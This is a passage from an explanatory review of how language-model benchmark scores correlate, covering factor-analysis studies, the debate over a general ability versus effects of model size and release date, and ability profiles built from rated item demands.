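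Some of the agreement may also come from how well models handle multiple-choice questions, since nine of the 12 tests were sets of questions from MMLU and shared that format. But how similar two tests look is a poor guide to whether they rank models alike. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, one meant to measure quantitative reasoning and the other mathematical accomplishment. Both sets were short, but judging by their reported reliability, random error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.8. By contrast, a test of choosing the most likely end to a story and a test of filling blanks in sentences correlated at 0.95.

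### What is left after the first component?

Benchmark scores can have other components even when the first one explains most of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the first component in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. For this analysis, Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It used the best result when a model had several reasoning settings, and filled in missing scores from the five most similar models.

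The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, the first component's weights always have the same sign, so the positive weights aren't additional evidence of a general capability.

That left about half the variance for everything else. To find out whether any of it was more than noise, Epoch AI used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those found in random data of the same size. The second component was "borderline significant", and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. These benchmarks therefore supply evidence of at most one further dimension, and it covers only part of the remaining half. The following benchmarks made up over 80% of its weight:

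| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicts where a falling ball will land | −0.28 |
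| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves very hard mathematics problems | −0.26 |

A model that scores one standard deviation above average on all seven benchmarks gets 0.58 on this component, because the positive weights add 1.47 and the negative ones subtract 0.89. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on the four agent benchmarks and one below on the other three gets 2.36. An uneven pattern of scores can therefore produce a much higher value on the component than being good at everything.

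The Epoch AI researcher who ran the analysis first read the second component as describing a model that was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, so it was named "Claudiness". The five lowest, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI. A high score doesn't mean that a model is better or worse overall, because this component is calculated to be independent of the first. It works like the contrast between text and pictures in the six-benchmark example.

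Claudiness is weaker evidence of a separate ability than its name might suggest. Epoch AI chose the name after seeing which models scored highest on it, and all of those models date from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's method for filling in missing scores may also have made Claude models look more alike than they are. When a Claude model had no score on a benchmark, the method used scores from the five most similar models, which probably included other Claude models.

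### Why do researchers count different numbers of factors?

Researchers working with other collections of scores have found anything from one factor to eight. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight. Haznitrama and colleagues found one when they analysed ordinary benchmarks before presenting their clinical tests, and so did Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

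| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule, 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis and two other rules | 1 |

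The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues used HELM, a collection of language-model tests, and interpreted their three factors as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Most of the language-modelling tasks tested how well a model predicts the next piece of text. GPT-NeoX scored highest on the language-modelling factor but below average on the other two. The later studies in the table left out such prediction tasks, so they had little chance of finding this factor.

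The number of tests also limits how many factors an analysis can find. Twelve tests give 66 correlations to explain, but eight factors would need 68 loadings, even after allowing for rotation. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Zhu could have found eight factors, however many abilities the models had.

Maimon and colleagues chose how many components to keep using Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it covers more variance than a single test does. They also aimed to cover 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many components when there are many tests and few models. If 60 models had purely random scores on 44 unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3, and well over a dozen would exceed 1. A factor that passes this rule in a table of that size could easily be noise.

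Some of the eight factors look weak. The strongest loading on the factor named for social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the test that best represents it. The factors also separate tests that seem to measure the same skill. MNLI and RTE both test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, but MNLI belongs to the factor for general language understanding and RTE belongs to a different one.

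To check whether the eight factors were stable, Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, each time leaving out a random 30% of the models. All eight factors reappeared every time, but the reduced samples shared most of their models with the full one, so accidental patterns could reappear too. In a harder check on a different leaderboard, for models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, they fitted six factors separately to groups with no models in common. The first three factors matched well, but the fifth and sixth didn't. The researchers describe eight factors as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim that this is the one correct number.

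Rotation changes the number of factors in a subtler way. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and tries to tie each one to a few tests. As in the example with text and pictures, this can break up a general factor that is visible before rotation. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, which is compatible with a general factor above them. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single component would have covered at least 58% of the variance in the same scores that the three factors describe.

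Poor fit is another reason to add factors. Ilić and Gignac planned a model with four abilities under a general one, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one dimension. But a one-factor model scored only 0.81 on a measure of fit that should reach 0.95, and a two-factor model scored 0.87. Their final model had a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of tests that agreed unusually closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls this a two-factor model, while Zhu cites the same study for its general factor.

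Burnell and colleagues' factor model fit its data even less well, scoring 0.70 on a similar measure, as might be expected when 81 loadings are estimated from only 29 AI models. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced the same three factors but couldn't assign the law-school admission test to any of them. Their result is best read as tentative evidence about models from 2020 to early 2023.

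The strongest evidence for a single dominant dimension comes from more recent models. Across Zhu's 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor that accounted for 75%. The two results aren't independent, because both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Haznitrama and colleagues see the result as a failing of the benchmarks, because running ten tests that measure the same thing adds little to running one. Scores on their own picture puzzles hardly correlated with models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks. That comparison involved very few models, but it is a reason to think a broader set of tests would reveal more dimensions.

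Zhu also tried to determine the number of factors by testing how well they predicted each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. Every stopping rule had indicated that one factor was enough, but three factors predicted better than one. They reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The improvement held for any number of factors from two to five, and for the other eight benchmarks.

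The gain holds under the linear methods that predicted best, but it is less than 4% of the variance, and it reversed when Zhu used methods that combine decision trees. Some of the 96 "models" are also the same model at different reasoning settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 96 distinct models would. Ranking recent models on mainstream benchmarks by a single number loses little information. Keeping more numbers could slightly help someone predict how a particular model will do on a particular kind of work.

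## Is the shared dimension a general ability or a by-product of scale and release date?

A strong first factor shows that models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, but not why. Psychologists have argued about what causes this pattern in human test scores since Spearman's time, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies their distinction between psychometric and psychological g to AI. Psychometric g is a pattern that can be calculated from test scores, while psychological g is a single capacity hypothesized to cause that pattern.

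A common factor could even be a consequence of the scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most models of intelligence treat g as a cause of test results, though researchers can also define a variable as their consequence. For example, a decathlete's points total is a consequence of results in ten events, and it would be odd to say that a high total caused a long jump.

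### Positive correlations without a general ability

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson disputed Spearman's proof that one general factor lies behind all mental tests. According to *A gaggle of g's*, a history of their dispute, Thomson began by using dice experiments to show that overlapping factors can produce the correlations Spearman had relied on. His idea, which became known as sampling theory, was that each test draws on many small skills, and two tests correlate because they share some of them.

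Suppose that six skills vary independently across AI models, and that each benchmark score is the sum of four of them:

```
                          maths   programming   reading
following long sentences    x                      x
knowing general facts       x                      x
handling symbols            x          x
planning several steps      x          x
obeying instructions                   x           x
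finding details                        x           x
```

Each benchmark tests four skills and shares two of them with each of the other benchmarks, so each pair correlates at 0.5. The first principal component covers 67% of the variance, and a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every benchmark reproduces all three correlations exactly. But no skill appears in all three benchmarks, so nothing in this example corresponds to the factor.

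Larger collections of tests behave in the same way. If test i draws at random on a share pᵢ of a very large number of equally important skills, the correlation between tests i and j is about

√(pᵢpⱼ)

In Spearman's model the correlation is λᵢλⱼ, so the two models give the same correlations whenever each loading λᵢ equals √pᵢ, and the correlations alone can't distinguish them.

The strong correlations between benchmark scores weaken the sampling-theory objection to a general ability. The average rank correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. If all the benchmarks drew on equally many skills, each would need about 79% of all the skills, compared with about half for mental tests in people. A defender could reasonably say that a set of skills used by almost every task is a general ability with many parts. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive manifold under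 sampling theory as essentially a measurement artifact that would disappear if each test measured only its intended attribute, but it also argues that such tests probably can't be built.

Another explanation, mutualism, comes from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They proposed that separate mental processes help one another develop. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading enlarges the child's vocabulary. In a simplified version with two skills, let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that the skills would reach alone, and let m be how much each one adds to the other:

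x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂
x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

If K₁ and K₂ vary equally and independently from person to person, the final levels x₁ and x₂ correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.25 the correlation is 0.47, about the average for mental tests in people, even though the two skills started out unrelated. According to *Network Psychometrics* (2016), simple models in which variables affect one another tend to produce data that fit a latent-variable model. Something similar might happen while an AI model trains, since a model that follows long sentences better can learn more from a mathematics textbook.

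### Why AI scores would rise together anyway

AI models' scores on different benchmarks can also rise together for reasons that don't apply to people. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Companies train with important benchmarks in mind, which could raise several well-known scores together without improving anything else.

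Release date alone can produce a substantial correlation between benchmark scores. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. If these two benchmarks had nothing in common except improvement over time, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

A language model's size, the number of parameters that training adjusts, also matters. When developers increase parameters, training data and computation together in the right proportions, models get better at predicting text along a smooth curve, and their benchmark scores usually rise as well. Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this makes human factor analysis a poor fit for AI, because people have no design setting that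 predicts most of their test scores. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

### What happens when researchers remove model size

Kearns took 4,395 openly available models and their scores on 19 groups of questions from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The questions range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm, and all of them are multiple choice. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. He then fitted a curve to each group,

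expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

where n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing. β determines the size at which scores start to climb, and α how steeply they climb. Subtracting the expected score leaves how much better or worse a model did than its size predicts. The average correlation between these remainders was 0.48.

Model size explains some of the agreement among benchmark scores but leaves much of it unexplained. After controlling for size, the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. The remaining positive correlations were about as strong as those among human test scores.

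Kearns instead emphasizes that an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the groups shared. Models' scores on this factor depended heavily on their size (R² = 0.474). He concluded that the factor is a proxy for size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor probably is too.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size one of the inputs. Each ability has the form

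ability = w · log n + a remainder specific to the model

and the abilities then determine the scores through a curve instead of a straight line. There was no dominant factor in this version. Three factors covered 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The largest was strongest on counting and reading simple tables. Another was strongest on sarcasm and judgments about causes, and improved mainly in larger models. The smallest of the three covered tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them, and appeared mostly in the largest models.

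However, Kearns got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, when he ran the curved version without size as an input. Replacing the straight line with a curve was therefore enough to split the dominant factor. All three factors still rose with size. The experiment is thus weaker evidence than he claims that the general factor was an illusion created by scale. It shows that the number of factors depends on how researchers assume ability turns into a score.

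The pattern of abilities appearing at different model sizes is also ambiguous, because even if there were only one ability, easy tasks would improve first and hard ones only in larger models. Fitting a curve should largely account for this, but when small models guess on a hard task, their scores contain no information about their ability.

Kearns also tested whether his factors predicted scores better than principal components. He held out each group of questions in turn, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of models and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his factors, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for the number of parameters alone. His factors beat principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and roughly 70% of it came from one group of questions,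 about working out when a person could have done something given what they did that day. The comparison with size is more informative, because scores on other tasks predicted scores on a new task much better than the number of parameters did, so they must carry information that size doesn't.

### What happens when researchers remove release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

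Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One was that the first factor would account for more than half of the common variance, and it accounted for 74.5%. Zhu calculated this share after extracting three factors, because a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition. The first factor tracked release date, with an R² of 0.505.

Zhu then subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The plan had required a drop of at least 15 points, so Zhu reported that prediction as failed. Zhu was right to apply the threshold strictly, but the 0.1-point miss matters little. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so these 96 configurations can't show whether removing the date trend weakens the factor a lot or not at all.

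The size of the drop changed in other versions of the analysis. With one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, it was 24.1 points. For 58 configurations whose training computation was known, removing the date trend lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes the smaller drop to the overlap between date and computation, since later models are usually larger. It may also reflect instability in these estimates.

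Zhu tested how well scores on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work could be predicted. Release timing and scale alone explained about 46% of the variation in a held-out benchmark, while the average of a model's scores on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. If the shared dimension reflected only when companies released their models, the average score would add little to a prediction based on the date.

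Using several factors raised the figure to 81%. Only linear methods showed such a gain, but they fitted these benchmarks better than decision trees did. Zhu points out that the gain doesn't contradict the finding of one factor, because the two tests have different thresholds. A second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 in a sample of this size, and the observed value was 0.91. An extra dimension could be real and useful for prediction but still fall below that threshold.

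However, when one of the four work benchmarks was the target, Zhu's predictor could still use the other three. The gain from several factors therefore isn't evidence that these benchmarks measure a separate professional ability.

### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the table was empty because companies stop reporting old benchmarks and early models predate the new ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he removed the trend over time, it explained 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

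He also divided the models into periods and analysed each one separately, using the four benchmarks that remain when science is left out:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

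Krakauer reads this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In 2023, companies were building bigger models of the same type, so scores on different benchmarks rose together. Then they began to specialize, and from September 2024 some released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models gained more on hard mathematics and science than on tests of general knowledge.

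The story is plausible, but the final figure, 64%, is almost no evidence for it. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component explained more than 64% of the variance one time in twenty. The final figure comes from only four models, and with so few, chance would produce it more often. So 64% is compatible with four unrelated benchmarks, and also with a strong common factor and an unlucky sample. Krakauer acknowledges that his parallel analysis can't be applied to this period and calls the result descriptive.

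The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models and then seven. A correlation of 0.73 across seven models has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Saturation may also have contributed, since Krakauer estimates that the best scores on MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, were levelling off near 94%. When most models score close to the ceiling, random error makes up more of the remaining differences, and correlations shrink even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

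His other evidence of specialization is mostly a result of arithmetic. He removed the first component, correlated the remainders, and found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models improve in one area at the expense of another. But the first component was almost a plain average of the five scores, so a model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on mathematics has to be below it somewhere else. With five benchmarks, remainders that vary equally have an average correlation of −1/4, whatever the models are like.

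The correlations that stayed positive were between competition mathematics and hard science (0.59) and between school mathematics and programming (0.53). These pairs also had the highest correlations when he removed only the time trend, while the correlation between school mathematics and hard science was the lowest. This suggests that there are narrower abilities below the shared dimension, though the evidence is tentative because it comes from only 19 models.

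Krakauer's data provide one good argument against treating the factor as a by-product of time. The first component was significant in both of the middle periods, even though the models in each were released within a few months of each other. Those models can still differ enormously in size, so the result doesn't rule out scale as the explanation.

### Scale and date as causes of ability

A defender can accept that the shared dimension tracks model size and release date, and reply that a general ability would track them too. Suppose a school gives tests of arithmetic, vocabulary and reasoning to pupils aged 6 to 16. The scores will correlate strongly because older pupils do better on everything, and they will correlate less after the school adjusts for age. The 16-year-olds are still more capable than the 6-year-olds, because growing up and going to school made them so.

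Larger networks and better training methods may be what makes models generally able. If so, subtracting their effects would remove part of the ability the researcher wants to study. Zhu accepts this and says that adjusting for date "does not treat time as noise" because newer models bring real progress.

But shoe size also rises with age, so in the same school it would correlate with vocabulary. A common cause can make two things rise together without any ability linking them. The dispute is between two pictures:

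```
One ability:   size --> general ability --> maths, programming, reading

Many skills:   size --> maths skill -------> maths
               size --> programming skill -> programming
               size --> reading skill -----> reading
```

If benchmarks measured many separate skills and model size were the only cause those skills shared, models of the same size would show no correlation between benchmarks. Kearns still finds a correlation of 0.48 after accounting for size, which rules this out, at least if his curves describe the effect of size well. But the skills could still be separate and share other causes, such as better data, longer training or a more skilled research team, and no leaderboard records all of these.

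### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views predict different patterns of improvement. Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9 on general ability and reading has a loading of 0.6. If model size and training data affect scores only through general ability, a larger model that gains 0.5 in ability should gain 0.45 on mathematics and 0.30 on reading. Better training data that add 0.2 to ability should raise the scores by 0.18 and 0.12, which is the same 3 to 2 ratio. If better data raise reading more than mathematics, they don't affect scores through general ability alone.

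Kearns's results could provide a rough version of this check. Model size explained 52% of the variation on questions about funny misspellings of names, but only 12% on questions about who is lying. The square roots of these figures give correlations with size of about 0.72 and 0.35. If size affects scores only through one ability, the name questions should depend on that ability about twice as strongly as the lying questions.

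Experiments would be more convincing. A developer could train otherwise identical models at several sizes, then hold size fixed and vary the data or training method, and compare the patterns of gains across many benchmarks. It could also give one copy of a model much more programming practice and see which other scores rise. Sampling theory predicts gains on tasks that share skills with programming and little change elsewhere. If the practice improved a single general ability, scores would rise on every task that depends on it. If only programming scores rose, the practice might have improved a specific programming skill without changing the general ability.

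Zhu says leaderboards can't provide the counterfactual needed to separate real improvement from the passage of time, and Kearns says his data don't rigorously support causal claims. Both recommend further tests, and Kearns suggests using mechanistic interpretability to intervene on the parts of a network linked to an ability. Benchmark-specific training is easier to check for. If companies have raised scores on famous benchmarks together without improving much else, a model's average on them should poorly predict its rank on a benchmark released after its training ended.

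### How much of the argument from structure survives

The argument's conclusion, that a score on one benchmark carries information about something the others share, still holds after all three studies. If one of two models of the same size beats the other on one group of Kearns's questions, a correlation of 0.48 implies that it will also win on another group about 66% of the time, assuming the remainders roughly follow a bell curve. The figure is about 72% when size is ignored. Accounting for size therefore shrinks the advantage over a coin toss by about a quarter, which is a real loss but leaves most of the information.

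A buyer choosing between models of similar size and date can therefore learn something general from a benchmark, though less than a leaderboard covering several years would suggest. A model's lead over an older, smaller one is weak evidence of anything special about it, because almost any new, larger model would have the same lead.

The evidence doesn't establish that one general ability produces the scores, as Borsboom would require, because sampling, mutualism and separate skills that grow with scale could each produce a dominant factor without a single attribute behind it. On Cronbach and Meehl's less demanding account, "general ability" could name the pattern itself, so long as it predicts how models will do on further tests, which it has so far. A defender who takes this option can't use general ability to explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

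The prediction also depends on how companies currently build models. They train large general-purpose systems on broad data, which raises most scores together. A company could train a small model intensively on mathematics and get the same 85% on the 200 problems as a much larger general model. The correlations among existing models would not justify expecting the two to do equally well on law.

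## Do ability profiles explain and predict more than lists of scores?

If the small mathematics model and the large general one both score 85%, a law firm can't tell them apart by that number. A list of separate scores for law, chemistry and so on would cover only the tasks on it. The alternative is to estimate several abilities for each model, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of law, and check whether the estimates predict its results on items it hasn't tried.

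Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a particular task, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what it is able to do or learn to do. He thinks specialized systems need the first and general systems need the second. Designers put so much knowledge of the task into a specialized system that, in his view, its results often measure the designers. For example, he says it was really the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue that beat Kasparov.

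The usual average score is

average = Σ p(μ) · R(μ)

where R(μ) is the system's expected result on problem μ and p(μ) is the weight of that problem in the benchmark. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. It scores 65% if half the problems are easy and 50% if a fifth are, although the model is the same. An estimate of its ability should not change with the mix.

### From rated items to an ability profile

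Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, presented the most ambitious version of this idea in a March preprint. The journal *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The method starts with the items and rates each one on 18 scales of demand:

- Eleven scales cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe.
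- Five cover knowledge: natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday facts.
- Two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. These are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared online or in textbooks) and volume (how long a competent person would need).

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

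Each demand scale runs from 0 to "5+". A written rubric describes each level and gives three example items for it. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply these rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale, with three people per item, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would produce. On a six-point scale, this still allows a typical difference of about one level.

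The researchers then run a model on all the items. To estimate its ability in natural science, for example, they take the items at each level of that scale and discard those that make a higher demand on any other scale. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rates at the different levels. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science. It solved 62% of the items used for that estimate. If someone repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times each, the model's average would fall below 40%, but the estimate would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Estimating its ability on all 18 scales gives an ability profile. Unlike factor analysis, this method uses only the model's own answers, so adding other models to the study doesn't change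 its profile.

### A model meets an item

Suppose a model has a reasoning ability of 5 and a knowledge ability of 3. It gets a legal question that demands level 3 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. A simple formula for the chance of meeting one demand is

1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

| | Model's ability | Item's demand | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Knowledge | 3 | 4 | 27% |

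If the model has to meet both demands, and the two chances are independent, it succeeds about 24% of the time. Raising its reasoning from 5 to 7 would increase this only to 26%, but raising its knowledge from 3 to 5 would increase it to 64%. So the profile, unlike an average score, predicts a probable failure and attributes it to a lack of knowledge.

The prediction also depends on how abilities combine. If strong reasoning could make up for weak knowledge, one might average the two differences between ability and demand, which gives +0.5 and a 62% chance of success. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead train a random forest (a program that combines many decision trees) for each model. It uses an item's 19 ratings to predict whether the model will solve the item.

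They use ability profiles to explain scores that seem to conflict. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. It solves 90.5% of GSM8K problems, which typically have demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. It solves only 13.3% of the harder version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. On GPQA, the graduate science benchmark, it solves 59.1%, slightly less than on the easier version of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more scientific knowledge.

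This explains the scores better than arguing over whether the model "can reason", but it's easier to explain four known scores than to predict unknown ones.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues report the random forest's accuracy as an AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They also report calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. These are averages for 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

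| Items to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The strongest alternative was a language model that the researchers trained to predict success from the text of the question. It matched the random forest on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned cues specific to its training benchmarks. It also took about 300 GPU hours per model, while the random forest took about four seconds once GPT-4o had rated the items.

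Zhou and colleagues also compare their method with average accuracy, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every item the same probability. This baseline is too easy to beat, since most people have a list of scores rather than one average. Suppose a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another of the same size. Predicting each benchmark's score for all of its items gives an AUROC of about 0.81. So for items from benchmarks with known scores, a list of scores could do nearly as well as the demand ratings. The ratings have a clear advantage when a benchmark or task has no score yet.

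In the 2025 preprint, ability profiles predicted performance less well on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, and the drop was larger for reasoning models. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 lower for reasoning models and 0.01 to 0.06 lower for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overall decline partly to a shortage of very hard items. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, solved 84% of the whole collection.

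This shortage also affects the profiles. Zhou and colleagues say that their scales don't saturate because they have no upper limit, and some abilities come out above 5. But the ratings stop at "5+", so those estimates extrapolate beyond the data and assume that success falls to zero at level 20. The strongest models of 2026 are far better than o1 at mathematics and science, so measuring them would require harder items and new levels. Zhou and colleagues accept that the scales need extending. They also built the scales, chose the items and ran these tests themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

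### What the benchmarks were testing

The ratings can also be used to check whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests, without running any model. Zhou and colleagues require the benchmark to be both sensitive and specific. It is sensitive to an ability if its items vary enough in how much of that ability they demand, with an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is specific if its average demand on every unrelated scale is below 2.

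None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Here are some of the mismatches:

| Benchmark | Claimed subject | Demands that varied enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | logical reasoning | applied and social science knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | medical calculation | attention to detail in long texts |
| TempReason | reasoning about time | everyday knowledge |
| SAT | critical thinking and problem-solving | atypicality |

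A model that fails a MedCalcBench item may therefore have missed a number in the patient's notes rather than miscalculated. To address this problem, Bean and colleagues advised measuring only the intended ability, and the ratings give developers a way to do that.

The sensitivity condition is sometimes too strict. If every problem in a benchmark demanded level 4 quantitative reasoning, the standard deviation would be zero and the benchmark would fail, although it would be a good test of whether a model had reached level 4. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, passes for logical reasoning and abstraction but fails for quantitative reasoning, and it would be strange to conclude that olympiad problems don't test that. The evidence that benchmarks include unrelated demands is more convincing, because a high average demand on an unrelated scale is a problem however the other demands vary.

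### Inferring abilities from a pattern of failures

Zhou and colleagues have a language model rate the demands of each item, but researchers can also work out the demands themselves. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent in a simulated arena that fails to reach a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent might not understand that the hidden reward still exists, might have forgotten where it was, or might be unable to steer around the wall. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and steering, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

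To do this systematically, the researchers draw a diagram that connects features of each task to abilities, and abilities to success. They start with no strong assumptions about what an agent can do and use Bayesian inference to find the ability levels that best fit its successes and failures. They applied this to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI competition and 69 of its tests. Each test had four recorded features: the size of the reward, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. The diagram included two abilities, navigation and vision, plus a preference for turning left or right and random noise.

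The method multiplies the chances of success at navigation and vision, because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. Some agents with middling results had noticeably different levels of the two abilities, which a single success rate would not have shown.

These estimates are unusually easy to interpret. Navigation ability is measured on the same scale as the distance to the reward, and visual ability on the same scale as the reward's size, so each estimate shows how far away or how small a reward the agent can handle. But the agents that passed nearly every test got close to the maximum on both scales, so the method can't show how much better they might be. The estimates also depend on the diagram. If some agents failed because of poor memory, the method would have to attribute those failures to bad navigation, bad vision or noise. Zhou and colleagues argue that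 such methods are hard to use widely because experts have to design the diagram and label the items, and they use GPT-4o's ratings to avoid this problem.

### Predicting new scores from old ones

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, don't require anyone to name abilities in advance. Researchers collect many models' scores on standard benchmarks and reduce them to a few principal components. They then fit a relation between the components and the scores on a target task, using models that have already tried it:

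transformed score on the task ≈ a + b₁·PC₁ + b₂·PC₂ + b₃·PC₃

A model's standard scores then predict its score on the target task. Zhou and colleagues explain that the components also rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A company can therefore estimate the score of a larger model from the same family before training it.

This is useful for planning, but the components aren't interpretable abilities. Each is a mixture of scores that changes when researchers add models or benchmarks, and people have to guess afterwards what it represents. Kearns suspects that a dominant factor mostly reflects model size, which is another reason not to call the first component reasoning. The method predicts a model's average on a task, not whether it will solve a particular item, and it needs other models' results on that task. Zhu found that several factors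 predicted work benchmarks slightly better than one did, which supports keeping more than one component but doesn't show what any of them represents.

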